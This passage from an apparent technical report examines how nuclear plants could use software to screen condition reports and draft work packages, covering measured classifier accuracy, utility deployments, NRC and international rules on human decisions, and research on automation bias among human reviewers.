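EPRI estimates, again from anecdotal experience, that people get 1 to 2 per cent of the most important fields wrong. If staff mislabelled 2 per cent of reports at random, perfect software would appear to make 120 mistakes in 6,000 reports. In the INL test, the software's labels differed from those of staff on about 397 reports. If its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it would have made about 290 actual mistakes. This correction is only rough, because both staff and software probably make more mistakes on difficult reports.

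Random mistakes by staff lower the software's measured accuracy, but consistent mistakes can hide its errors. If a utility always mislabelled inactive boric acid leaks as "not a CAQ", software trained on those reports would learn to do the same, and its errors would be counted as correct because they matched the staff's labels. A plant could find this kind of error only by having someone re-examine a sample of reports without seeing the old labels.

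To find inconsistent labels, Al Rashdan and colleagues looked for similar reports with different labels. They took 4,000 reports from each dataset, half of them CAQs, and compared label consistency with the accuracy of a simple model.

| Dataset | Consistency score | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 50.3 | 51.7% |
| Utility 1 | 58.4 | 76.9% |
| Utility 2 | 61.0 | 71.9% |
| Utility 3, one period | 65.3 | 85.9% |
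| Utility 3, another period | 63.6 | 81.9% |
| Utility 4 | 63.6 | 82.0% |
| Utility 5 | 66.0 | 88.9% |

More consistent labels generally went with higher accuracy. Utility 1 is an exception, since its labels were less consistent than Utility 2's but its model was more accurate. The gap of 17 percentage points between Utilities 2 and 5 is large enough that a vendor's results at one utility are weak evidence of how well its model would work at another.

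Alvey and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved models between utilities. A model trained at one utility scored 84 per cent on that utility's reports and 77 per cent on those of a second utility. The second utility's model scored 90 per cent on its own utility's reports and 75 per cent on the first's. A model trained on both sets of reports did at least as well as each local model, even though it used fewer fields. Pooling reports can help, but a plant still needs to set its thresholds using its own reports.

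The models came from INL's MIRACLE software, which also assigns topics to reports so that staff can track trends. To test that function, an expert assigned about 500 topics to more than 150 reports, choosing from a list of 119. A new method seemed much better than the old one, but the human labels again limited the test. The expert had also struggled to pick all the right topics, so the researchers could not say how much better the new method was.

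### Why the most serious reports are hardest

Software has few significant conditions adverse to quality (SCAQs) to learn from, even when utilities pool their reports. One of the five utilities had only 6 SCAQs in about 83,000 reports. Al Rashdan and colleagues tried several methods and set each to find about 30 per cent of the SCAQs, to compare their false alarms.

| Method | Data | SCAQs found | False alarms |
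|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from SCAQ labels only | One utility | 2 of 6 | 56,363 |
| Learn from SCAQ labels only | Five utilities | 33 of 112 | 3,974 |
| Look for reports similar to known SCAQs | One utility | 2 of 6 | 7,504 |
| Learn from CAQs and SCAQs on one scale | One utility | 2 of 6 | 578 |
| Learn from CAQs and SCAQs on one scale | Five utilities | 34 of 112 | 36 |

The method with the fewest false alarms predicts significance as a number. The researchers scored ordinary reports 0, CAQs 1 and SCAQs 100, then trained ridge regression to predict the score. The software could then learn from the many ordinary CAQs which words suggest a safety problem, and from the SCAQs which words suggest a severe one.

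With data from all five utilities, about half of this method's alarms were correct, which is remarkable given that only about one report in 7,500 is an SCAQ. The researchers report an F1 score 1,245 times the baseline's, but the baseline was close to zero. The software still missed 78 of the 112 SCAQs. It could help staff find serious reports sooner, but it could not safely decide which reports are not SCAQs. A lower threshold would find more SCAQs but also raise more false alarms.

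Missing the SCAQ label is less dangerous if the software still calls the report a CAQ or sends it to a person. The most useful number for a plant would be how many of the 112 SCAQs the CAQ software confidently labelled "not a CAQ", but the published counts don't separate these reports. Other researchers with the same data could count them without building a new model.

EPRI advises leaving SCAQs to people, but they must first be identified. One safeguard is a fixed rule that sends certain reports to people whatever their score. EPRI's examples are reports that mention safety culture and reports by a plant's auditors. A plant could add every report about the reactor coolant system or emergency cooling. Specialists would then read many trivial reports, but the plant would no longer depend on software to recognise a kind of event that was rare in its training data.

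### What utilities have built

EPRI surveyed eight unnamed utilities in 2021 and 2022. Three did not reply and had published nothing. The other five were at very different stages.

| Utility | What the software does | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Screens reports and looks for equipment failures that count under an NRC maintenance rule | Failure checks in use since late 2019; screening pilot due in early 2022 |
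| D | Recommends the CAQ label, severity and responsible group | In use since August 2020 |
| E | Sets a report's priority | 2020 pilot reached about 79% accuracy, too low to automate |
| G | Assigns trend codes and screens reports | Trend codes fully automated since mid-2019; some screening automated since summer 2021 |
| H | Recommends screening fields and corrective actions | First version planned for 2022 |

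Utility A's project is probably the Exelon project that Alvey and colleagues presented, because the designs match. Utility H worked with INL and planned to show results in a tool called CAP Intelligence Advisor, where staff can review reports and linked actions. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes screening software with almost the same name, CAP Intelligent Advisor. EPRI gives no accuracy figures for Utility H's tool.

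Utility G, which handles about 20,000 reports a year, went furthest with automation. Its software assigns all the trend codes, the labels that staff use to spot recurring problems. Trend codes suit full automation because a wrong one does little harm and, by EPRI's estimate, people get at least 25 per cent of them wrong.

Utility G automated screening more slowly. From autumn 2019 to summer 2021 the software only made recommendations, and then it began to decide the clearest cases. EPRI says the utility started with about 10 per cent of reports, and elsewhere puts the automated share at about 20 per cent, or some 4,000 a year. Reports that the software decides skip the screening committee but still go to a management review, where a person can correct the label. The utility reported 100 per cent accuracy on severity.

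At Utility D, screening 9,000 reports a year cost about $1.01 million, or $112 each. The utility paid $250,000 for a system based on IBM's Watson software and $125,000 a year after that. Staff marked the important words in 750 past reports to train it. Accuracy on the CAQ label rose from 82.8 per cent in the pilot to 96.9 per cent after more training. The software got both the label and the severity right in 80 per cent of reports. The utility dropped its screening meeting, and staff began to review only the exceptions.

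EPRI says this cut the cost of screening to about $13 a report. But the yearly fee alone is nearly $14 a report, so the $13 figure seems to leave out the time of staff who still handle exceptions. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the utility's reports were CAQs.

EPRI recommends a gradual introduction like Utility G's. The plant first tests the software on old reports, then shows its recommendations to staff who still make every decision, and finally lets high-confidence labels take effect automatically. EPRI calls this last step "semi-automation", although the high-confidence labels are fully automated. It suggests starting with trend codes and automating several less risky decisions before CAQ screening. It also recommends an emergency stop that returns all reports to people if the software starts to fail. EPRI estimates that a full screening system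 costs about $520,000 to set up and $50,000 a year to maintain.

The survey found that no utility monitored its screening software as it would other essential software, and EPRI saw no specific quality control methods. Most utilities relied on staff noticing mistakes during the usual reviews. Utility G's claim of 100 per cent accuracy is therefore hard to assess, because a manager who expects the label to be right may not look closely. If Utility G followed EPRI's advice and did blind checks on 5 to 10 per cent of its 4,000 automated reports, it would check 200 to 400 a year. If it found no mistakes, it could conclude that the error rate was probably below about 1 per cent, but it would need several more years of checks to show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent.

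## What nuclear regulation requires of people

US nuclear rules seldom require a person to make a work decision. Most require a result, such as finding and correcting faults, and let the plant choose how to achieve it. A few specify what kind of person must make a decision, and in those cases the plant can't simply let the software's answer take effect. Much of what staff consider compulsory is industry practice rather than regulation, and a plant can usually change it on its own.

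The report of dried boric acid involves all of these. The plant must promptly correct a condition adverse to quality (CAQ), but no rule specifies who or what must recognise it as one. A senior reactor operator (SRO) must decide whether the affected equipment is operable. The daily meeting where five people discuss the report is a custom, and one utility in EPRI's survey has dropped it. No NRC rule requires an SRO to set a job's priority during scoping, though plants have good reasons to want an operator's knowledge at that stage.

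The NRC is rewriting many of its rules after a May 2025 executive order. A forum post by Marlin (2026), *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, describes a 550-page proposal on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, with a final rule expected in December 2026. The wording of long-standing rules may change, so a plant should check the current text before automating a decision that depends on it.

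### How far each rule limits automation

The quality assurance rules for US plants are in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50). They cover activities that affect safety-related equipment, such as the systems that shut the reactor down or cool it in an accident. The other rules in the table are sections of Part 50, except the operability guidance, which the NRC writes for its inspectors. The last column gives an interpretation of the wording, not an NRC ruling.

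| Rule or guidance | Work decision | What it requires | Effect on full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix B, Criterion I | Who has authority over safety-related work | The plant puts duties in writing and stays responsible for work it delegates | Does not address it |
| Appendix B, Criterion VI | Approving instructions for safety-related work | "Authorized personnel" approve documents for release | Forbids it in effect |
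| Appendix B, Criterion X | Inspecting safety-related work | Individuals who did not do the work inspect it | Forbids it in effect |
| Appendix B, Criterion XVI | Labelling and correcting reported conditions | The plant promptly identifies and corrects CAQs | Does not address it |
| 50.65(a)(4) | Risk screening | The plant assesses and manages the added risk before maintenance | Does not address it |
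| 50.54(m) | None directly | Licensed operators staff the control room | Does not address it, but the operators must stay |
| 50.59 | Whether a change to the plant needs NRC approval | The plant records its reasons in writing | Does not address it |
| Operability guidance | Operability determination | A senior licensed operator on shift makes the decision | Forbids it in effect |

None of these rules bans software outright. The rules marked "forbids it in effect" in the table require a person to do something that full automation would remove.

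Criterion XVI gives a plant the most freedom in how it complies but very little in the result it must achieve. A plant may use software to label every condition report, but it breaks the rule if a real CAQ goes uncorrected, whether a person or software labelled it. The software in the INL test missed about one CAQ in six. Not all of those misses would be violations, because plants often repair things they have labelled "not a CAQ". But a plant could not defend an uncorrected CAQ by showing that its software is usually right.

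For a significant condition (SCAQ), Criterion XVI also requires the plant to report the condition, its cause and the correction to "appropriate levels of management". The plant must therefore tell a person about the most serious conditions, but the rule does not require a person to discover them.

Criterion X covers inspections of the work itself, such as checking that the crew repacked the valve according to the instructions. Software could compare photographs with a drawing, but someone who did not do the job would still have to carry out the inspection. The INL team also counts the final check that a work package is complete as a full saving. That is a check of records, so Criterion X probably doesn't prevent a plant from automating it. The supervisor's approval of finished work is harder to classify, because some plants may count it as the required inspection.

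### Operability determinations

When equipment can no longer perform its safety function, the technical specifications usually give the plant a limited time to restore it before requiring a further step, such as shutting down the reactor.

The NRC's Inspection Manual Chapter 0326 assigns the operability determination to a senior licensed operator on shift. The manual is for inspectors and does not bind plants, but the operating licence often has a similar effect. In the NRC's current standard technical specifications, which many plants have adopted at least in part, the time limit starts when such an operator determines that the plant no longer meets a required condition. If software classified a pump as inoperable at 2 a.m., the time limit at a plant with this wording would start only when the operator agreed. The plant could not delay the operator's decision to gain time, because the NRC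 expects a prompt determination.

The boric acid report shows why an operator's judgement is useful here. Technical specifications for pressurised water reactors typically allow a small amount of leakage past seals and packing, but none through the wall of a reactor coolant pipe. Either kind of leak could leave a white crust, and the person who reported it may not know which one did. The operator can send someone to look and ask an engineer whether the valve would still close before deciding.

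Under NRC guidance, the test is whether there is a reasonable expectation that the equipment will perform its function, and the operator needs an engineering reason for that expectation. A confidence score would not be enough, because a score of 0.97 may show only that similar reports were usually labeled "operable", not why this valve would close.

The INL researchers nonetheless treat the operability determination as fully or almost fully automatable. They estimate that about 600 of a unit's 6,000 yearly reports need a 40-minute check, which takes 400 hours and costs $80,000 a year. Software could find the relevant technical specification, collect past determinations and draft the reasoning. If the operator then needed only 10 minutes for each of these reports, the plant would save 300 hours a year and still comply.

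Automation might not save much money. Section 50.54(m) requires a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and another licensed operator at the controls. A plant can't reduce that crew even if software takes over some of its reading. The main benefit would be that operators could give the reactor more attention, and engineers would also save some time.

Software could screen the other 5,400 reports and remove those that don't concern equipment, such as a report of a cracked sidewalk, before they reach the operator. No rule prevents this. But if the software wrongly removes a report about a cooling pump, nobody makes the required determination, and the pump stays in service as if an operator had judged it operable. As with urgent reports, the plant could use the software only to reorder the list, or add a fixed rule that sends the operator any report naming a component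 in the technical specifications.

### Approving work packages

The INL estimate includes in its savings the full $867,000 a year spent on reviewing and approving finished work packages, which takes about 26 minutes per package. Plants cannot save all of this on safety-related work, because Criterion VI requires authorised personnel to review the instructions for adequacy and approve them.

An authorised person's one-time approval of the software is unlikely to count as approval of everything it writes, since the criterion applies to the documents, including changes to them. A plant would have a better argument if a person reviewed a standard set of instructions for repacking a type of valve, and software then selected it and filled in the valve's number and location. Plants already produce preventive maintenance orders from templates in much this way. If the software altered a step, the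 changed instructions would need a new review.

Appendix B does not cover packages for equipment with no safety-related function, such as office lights. If 3,000 of a unit's 10,000 yearly packages concerned safety-related equipment and each took the average time to approve, human approval of those would cost about $260,000 a year. The plant could consider automating approval of the other 7,000, which would account for the remaining $607,000. The 3,000 figure is invented, and the true split would vary by plant. Safety-related packages probably take longer to review, which would reduce the share of the cost open to automation.

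Each plant also has an NRC-accepted quality assurance program, which may contain stricter commitments than Appendix B. A common one is that someone other than the author must review a procedure. Another part of section 50.54 requires the plant to get NRC approval before weakening such a commitment. A review that looks like local habit can therefore be binding, and a planner who wants to drop it should first find out where the requirement comes from.

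### Risk screening and changes to the plant

Section 50.65(a)(4) requires a plant to "assess and manage" the increase in risk before it carries out maintenance. It does not specify who must do this, so the law did not require the INL team to leave risk screening to people. They did so because they considered it difficult.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, NUMARC 93-01, gives limits for the added chance of damaging the reactor core:

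*added risk = (yearly frequency of core damage during the work − normal yearly frequency) × length of the work in years*

If the result is below 1 in a million, the plant can use its normal work controls. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, it should consider factors that the calculation leaves out and take steps to manage the risk. Above 1 in 100,000, it should not normally choose to do the work in that way.

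Suppose the normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, and a three-day job raises it to 5 in 100,000. The added risk is 0.00004 × 3/365, or about 1 in 3 million, so normal controls are enough. If a second job on the same days raises the frequency to 50 in 100,000, the added risk is about 1 in 250,000, which falls in the middle range. A plant could let software clear combinations in the lowest range and send the others to engineers, as long as the list of equipment out of service is accurate.

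Section 50.59 applies when a plant wants to change equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis. The plant can make the change without NRC approval if it meets set criteria, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. A compensatory action may also need to be checked against these criteria. A bucket under a leak probably won't need this check, but a temporary hose that bypasses a valve might.

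At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, Nuclearn asked whether plants could fully automate the 50.59 process and compared how hard each of its three stages is for people and for AI.

| Stage | Relative number of cases | For people | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 50.59 apply? | 100 | Easy | Moderate |
| Does the change need a full evaluation? | 10 | Moderate | Easier |
| Does the change need NRC approval? | 1 | Difficult | Difficult |

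These are a vendor's ratings, not test results, but they suggest where a plant might begin. AI looks most useful in the middle stage, which Nuclearn rates as easier for AI than for people. The first stage has ten times as many cases, but people already find it easy, and a wrong "no" there ends the process. The rule requires a written evaluation with reasons but doesn't specify who must write it. In practice, plants use trained preparers and reviewers.

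Nuclearn's list of AI uses also includes deciding whether an equipment failure counts under 50.65, the maintenance rule, and whether the plant must report an event to the NRC. Reporting deadlines can be as short as an hour, so a fast draft is valuable, but there is little time to correct a wrong one.

The same software can fall under different rules depending on what it is used for. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, makes this point about ranking maintenance work, optimising maintenance intervals and training staff, and adds that using AI to set technical specifications would bring further requirements. A plant therefore can't assume that a legal answer for one use covers the others.

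### Who answers for a machine's decision

The company that holds the operating licence is responsible to the NRC for the plant's decisions, including those it leaves to software. Criterion I allows the company to delegate quality assurance work to contractors and consultants, but the company remains responsible for that work. The same should apply to software vendors. If a vendor's model mislabels a coolant leak, the company may have a contract claim against the vendor, but the NRC will still hold the company responsible.

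Responsibility inside the company is less clear. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write that when a machine makes decisions, a person may or may not be responsible for its behaviour, and that this could profoundly affect how regulators license operators and write rules.

An SRO who signs an operability determination drafted by software has made that determination and is accountable for it. The NRC can also take action against individual licence holders, so the SRO may face personal consequences. When software labels a report and nobody signs, no individual has made that decision, although people chose the threshold, accepted the test results and decided how many labels to audit. Criterion I requires the plant to set out in writing the duties of people and organisations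 whose work affects safety-related functions. The plant could sensibly apply this by naming an owner for each automated decision and giving that person authority to switch the software off.

A plant's records should also show when software made a decision. NRC rules require the records that a plant must keep to be complete and accurate in all material respects. If the software's label takes effect by default and the database enters the duty specialist's name, an inspector would wrongly conclude that the specialist had reviewed the report.

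### What the NRC's gap assessment found

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its rules could accommodate AI, and in October 2024 it published the resulting report by the Southwest Research Institute. The review covered NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods the NRC accepts for meeting its rules. According to the NRC's summary, the framework is "generally sufficient", but some areas need clarification or guidance.

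The researchers started with the guides because these are often more detailed than the regulations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They asked whether someone could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave enough help to evaluate the AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or at most one in seven, and sorted the gaps into eight types.

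The most common type concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which the guides assume a person does. A related type covers other implied manual actions. Both matter for work management because most preventive maintenance and required testing falls under instructions written for technicians and operators. The limit is firmer in radiation safety, where the guides imply that only certified professionals can do certain tasks, reflecting the underlying NRC requirements. Software could draft a radiation survey plan for the valve job, but it could not replace the professional.

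The assessment also considered training. If software took over some of the operators' functions, the NRC would have to decide whether training should still cover those functions and whether the system needed a way to hand control back to the operators. Other gaps concern special computations, tests before start-up, safety-related software and conditions in the control room, most of which are less relevant to work orders.

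Automation could conflict mainly with rules that involve human action, explicitly or by implication. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that most requirements specify only that an action must be completed, not what role people must play in it. The regulations also leave methods of calculation open, except that models of emergency core cooling and metal fracture must be based on physics.

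That conclusion supports automating much of work management, but the count of 71 guides is not a count of obstacles. A guide can be written on the assumption that a technician takes a reading without requiring that a person take it, while a single phrase in Criterion VI can affect thousands of work packages a year. The assessment looked for gaps across everything the NRC regulates, including hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive material, and did not examine each step of work management.

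### The principles of September 2024

The joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC sorts AI uses into four numbered regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does alone. The work management examples in the table are this report's illustrations, except for help with maintaining safety systems, which the paper mentions under region 3.

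| Region | Effect of a failure | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | A person, with AI's help | A specialist confirms a suggested trend code |
| 2 | Minimal | AI | Software assigns trend codes alone |
| 3 | Could be significant | A person, with AI's help | A reviewer approves an AI-drafted package for an emergency cooling pump |
| 4 | Could be significant | AI | The same package goes to the crew without approval |

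Region 2 covers the fully automated harmless decision that the NRC's own scale leaves out.

CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish region 3 from region 4 mainly by whether people can verify the output in time. By that test, some automated work decisions would be easier to justify than automated reactor control. A work package may be finished weeks before the job, which leaves ample time to check it if the plant assigns someone to do so.

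In one of the paper's examples, an AI system analyses data from the turbine side of the plant, which is not part of the reactor's safety systems, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often without good cause. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the safety systems have to respond more often, even though nobody would have called the original decision safety-related. Automating work on ordinary equipment first seems reasonable, but a plant that does so should check how failures of that equipment could affect the reactor.

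The regulators also warn that AI systems used at several reactors could fail in the same way at each. If a fleet uses one screening model, a phrase that causes an error at one site will probably cause the same error at the others, whereas separate screening teams would tend to make different mistakes. The regulators recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and conventional software to limit what the AI can output. For example, a rule could block the label "not a CAQ" on any report of a reactor coolant leak.

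The paper also advises plants to keep minimum qualifications for staff whose jobs AI assists, and to guard against people trusting a machine too much because it usually works. It states that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. That claim is too sweeping for a condition report classifier, because a plant can measure the classifier's common errors with random audits, but it is fair for rare failures.

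None of this is legally binding on plants. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three agencies, and that one regulator's acceptance of a use of AI does not commit the others to accept it.

### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canadian regulations, like those in the United States, specify who must do the work mainly for reactor operation. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies individual control room staff, and the regulations require a plant to have enough qualified workers to carry out its licensed activities safely. The plant's management system governs most decisions about maintenance paperwork.

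Britain's requirements for people cover more maintenance work than US requirements do. Standard conditions in every nuclear site licence require "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to perform duties that may affect safety. Licence Condition 28 requires such people to carry out the examination, maintenance and testing it covers, under the control and supervision of a suitably qualified person. The conditions don't mention software, and a British plant could still use it to sort reports or draft instructions. But a British plant would probably find it harder than a US plant to argue that nobody needs to confirm a screening decision that might affect safety.

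Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. It could apply to plants in France, Finland and other member states, but not to US plants. The high-risk list includes safety components used to manage and operate the electricity supply. Software that labels condition reports may not count as a safety component, because the Act uses that term for systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or only prepare for a human assessment. Software that decides alone whether two jobs can safely overlap would be more likely to count as high-risk.

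Where Article 14 applies, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to confirm each decision, so letting people veto or audit decisions might satisfy it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses on the Act's own list, such as electricity supply.

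### Existing rules or new guidance

The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that plants can benefit greatly from AI under the current rules. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, told the September 2025 workshop that plants had hundreds of uses for AI across all departments. Many, such as finding information and automating administrative tasks, fall outside NRC requirements. People validate the results and make the decisions. The institute wants any regulatory framework to be flexible and graded, with less scrutiny for less risky uses. It expects the first applications to the NRC to involve image and pattern recognition, with generative AI coming later.

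Cost is part of the industry's case. In the NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan (ML22175A206) Public Comment Table*, Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, which designs reactors, worried that the NRC would "what if us to death" by demanding so many models and uncertainty studies that AI would no longer be worth the money. The NRC replied that it understood the concern that requirements could push companies towards simpler and cheaper solutions. Golchert also asked whether a company that designed a product with AI and then tested it in the usual way would have to submit the AI. The NRC deferred that question. The equivalent question for a work package is easier to answer, because Criterion VI is met if an authorised person properly reviews the finished instructions, whether a planner or a model wrote the draft.

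The institute's argument is strongest for this kind of assistance. It is weaker for full automation because the current practice it describes relies on people to make the decisions. That practice cannot show that the rules are clear enough for a plant where people no longer make those decisions.

Some companies that sell AI want more precise guidance. Bradley Fox of Nuclearn objected to the phrase "could impact" in the NRC's draft levels of autonomy. He said that someone could in theory argue that almost any plant system, from a search tool to corrective action software, affects safety, and that inspectors might interpret the phrase differently. The NRC agreed that clear guidance would help, but said it could not yet say which AI applications might need its approval.

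Inspectors' views matter because much of this software would never go through a licensing review. Marty Murphy of the engineering firm Curtiss-Wright asked how the NRC would control new positions that emerged through inspection procedures. For example, a plant could buy screening software, run it for two years and then learn from an inspector that the NRC expected blind checks. The NRC pointed to its existing process for challenging new positions, but a plant would rather know what the NRC expects before buying the software.

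NRC staff also see a need for guidance. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quoted Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, describing the regulations as "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, while the agency considered more concise requirements. By September he was presenting a working group's comparison of nine options. The group preferred various kinds of staff guidance or a single regulatory guide for AI (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The less desirable options included making no changes, writing new regulations, revising the existing guides one by one, and relying on industry standards.

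Dennis's main argument for guidance was that without it, neither applicants nor the people evaluating their evidence know when that evidence is complete. He recommended that each subject area choose its own format, since a short desk guide might suit inspectors but would not help someone write a cybersecurity plan. He also asked whether the industry would rather have NRC guidance or lead the work itself.

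New guidance may take some time. The NRC gave no dates for guidance or rules on AI in the first version of its *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, and expected the work might continue beyond fiscal year 2027. The agency's page *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the NRC's current term for AI, briefly describes the next workshop, held on 15 September 2026. The workshop covered the agency's internal uses of AI and its progress on regulatory questions, and the description mentions no new requirement or guidance for plants.

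For work management, modest guidance is easier to justify than new regulations. Existing rules already establish who decides operability and who approves safety-related instructions, but not how a plant should show that automated screening is good enough, including how many labels to audit and which error rates to accept. A published NRC desk guide for inspectors that answered those questions would probably help plants more than a general statement about AI. Until then, a plant can discuss its plans with the NRC early, which Dennis says has helped applicants, and keep the test results that an inspector is likely to request.

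## How well people catch machine errors

A person who approves work packages or confirms CAQ labels protects the plant only if they notice when the software is wrong. A specialist who confirms every pre-filled label adds cost but no safety. Experiments in medicine and other fields have measured how often reviewers notice a machine's errors, and reviewers often do poorly. Studies with nuclear staff have instead mostly measured whether people like and trust the tools.

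### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If software labels the report of dried boric acid "not a CAQ" and the specialist agrees without reading the report closely, researchers call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a coordinator who relies on software to highlight urgent reports might miss a spreading leak that the software didn't highlight.

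Some of this reliance is reasonable. If 99 labels in 100 are right, close reading rarely changes anything, and the specialist has other work to do. But the rarer the errors, the harder they are to catch. In the earlier two-threshold example, the software dismisses 3,800 reports a year and gets 38 of them wrong. Someone who reviewed them all would read about 15 each working day and come across a mistake about once every seven working days.

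Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, and they missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a condition report is a different task, so the percentages would probably differ at a plant, but a specialist who has confirmed 300 correct labels in a row could easily miss a wrong one for the same reason.

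Attention also declines with time. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, cite older research in which people became less vigilant after about ten minutes of monitoring. That finding applies best to someone who watches a screen and waits. A specialist who has to open and answer each report is busier, but by the twentieth report may not be much more alert than someone watching a screen.

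Reviewers of work packages may also never learn what they missed. Dickerson and colleagues note that a bypass valve left closed or a component put back incorrectly could stop a passive cooling system from working in an emergency. If a drafting error in the instructions caused such a mistake, it might stay hidden until the plant needed the equipment.

The third problem is loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The study was observational, so a change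 in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Screening specialists could lose skill in the same way, which would matter most under referral, where they mainly see difficult reports. Maintenance staff could also have fewer chances to notice problems. Walker and colleagues point out that when a sensor replaces an inspection round, nobody is there to notice a leaking pipe next to the monitored pump.

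### Experiments with wrong answers

The closest match to a pre-filled CAQ label comes from breast cancer screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories, with a suggested category presented as coming from AI. They read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

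| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The task resembles CAQ screening because a trained person picks one of a few labels after seeing the machine's choice. However, it used images, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a plant would tolerate, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones and did not measure how the same radiologists did with no suggestion.

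These catch rates would make human review much less worthwhile. Under the earlier break-even rule, with 1 per cent of labels wrong and reviews costing $10 each, review would be worth its cost only if the average error cost more than about $2,200 when reviewers caught 45.5 per cent of errors, or more than about $5,000 when they caught 19.8 per cent.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in ChatGPT's written recommendations affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got sound recommendations, while the other got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The group given errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning,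 compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

Reviewing a drafted operability determination is similar, since the operator also has to decide whether a plausible argument fits the facts. But the operator can usually do more to check it, such as sending someone to look at the valve or calling an engineer. The study is small and had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared. It also does not show whether doctors given flawed AI advice do worse than doctors given no AI advice.

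*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made a decision, while tasks where people created something, such as text, tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI alone. For a plant, these results favour software that drafts work packages over software that proposes a label to a specialist, at least where the software labels more accurately than the specialist.

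### What the nuclear studies measured

*Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), reports the only nuclear trial among these studies that asked people to act on a model's output. The trial had two participants and concerned the circulating water system, which INL and PSEG Nuclear chose for their pilot. Debris can foul parts of this system. Each participant saw six scenarios in which a model classified the equipment as healthy or fouled with low, medium or high confidence. They then said whether they would recommend maintenance or wait for more information.

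The two participants received six "fouled" diagnoses in total and acted on one. The researchers had expected them to act on the four with medium or high confidence. Both participants disliked that the model used temperatures they considered useless for diagnosing fouling. They said they would trust it more if it reasoned as they did, and they wanted to see how the readings had changed over time.

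This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but two people are too few to generalise from, and the researchers could not tell whether waiting had been the right decision. The participants were also seeing the model for the first time. Nuclear staff habitually check readings against other sources before acting, which is a good defence against a faulty model. But it also limits the savings, and the researchers warn that operators who don't trust a model may take as long over a decision as before, or longer.

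In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (2023), Walker, Agarwal and colleagues showed a simplified version of the tool to people at a nuclear engineering conference and asked about their attitudes, collecting 32 responses. The display included the model's confidence and a chart of which measurements had influenced its answer.

| Question | Agreed or strongly agreed | Neutral | Disagreed or strongly disagreed |
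|---|---|---|---|
| Does the display give enough information to trust the recommendation? | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| Does the chart of influences make you more comfortable with it? | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Would you decide without fully understanding the algorithm? | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Would you trust the model over your own conclusion? | 7 | 16 | 9 |

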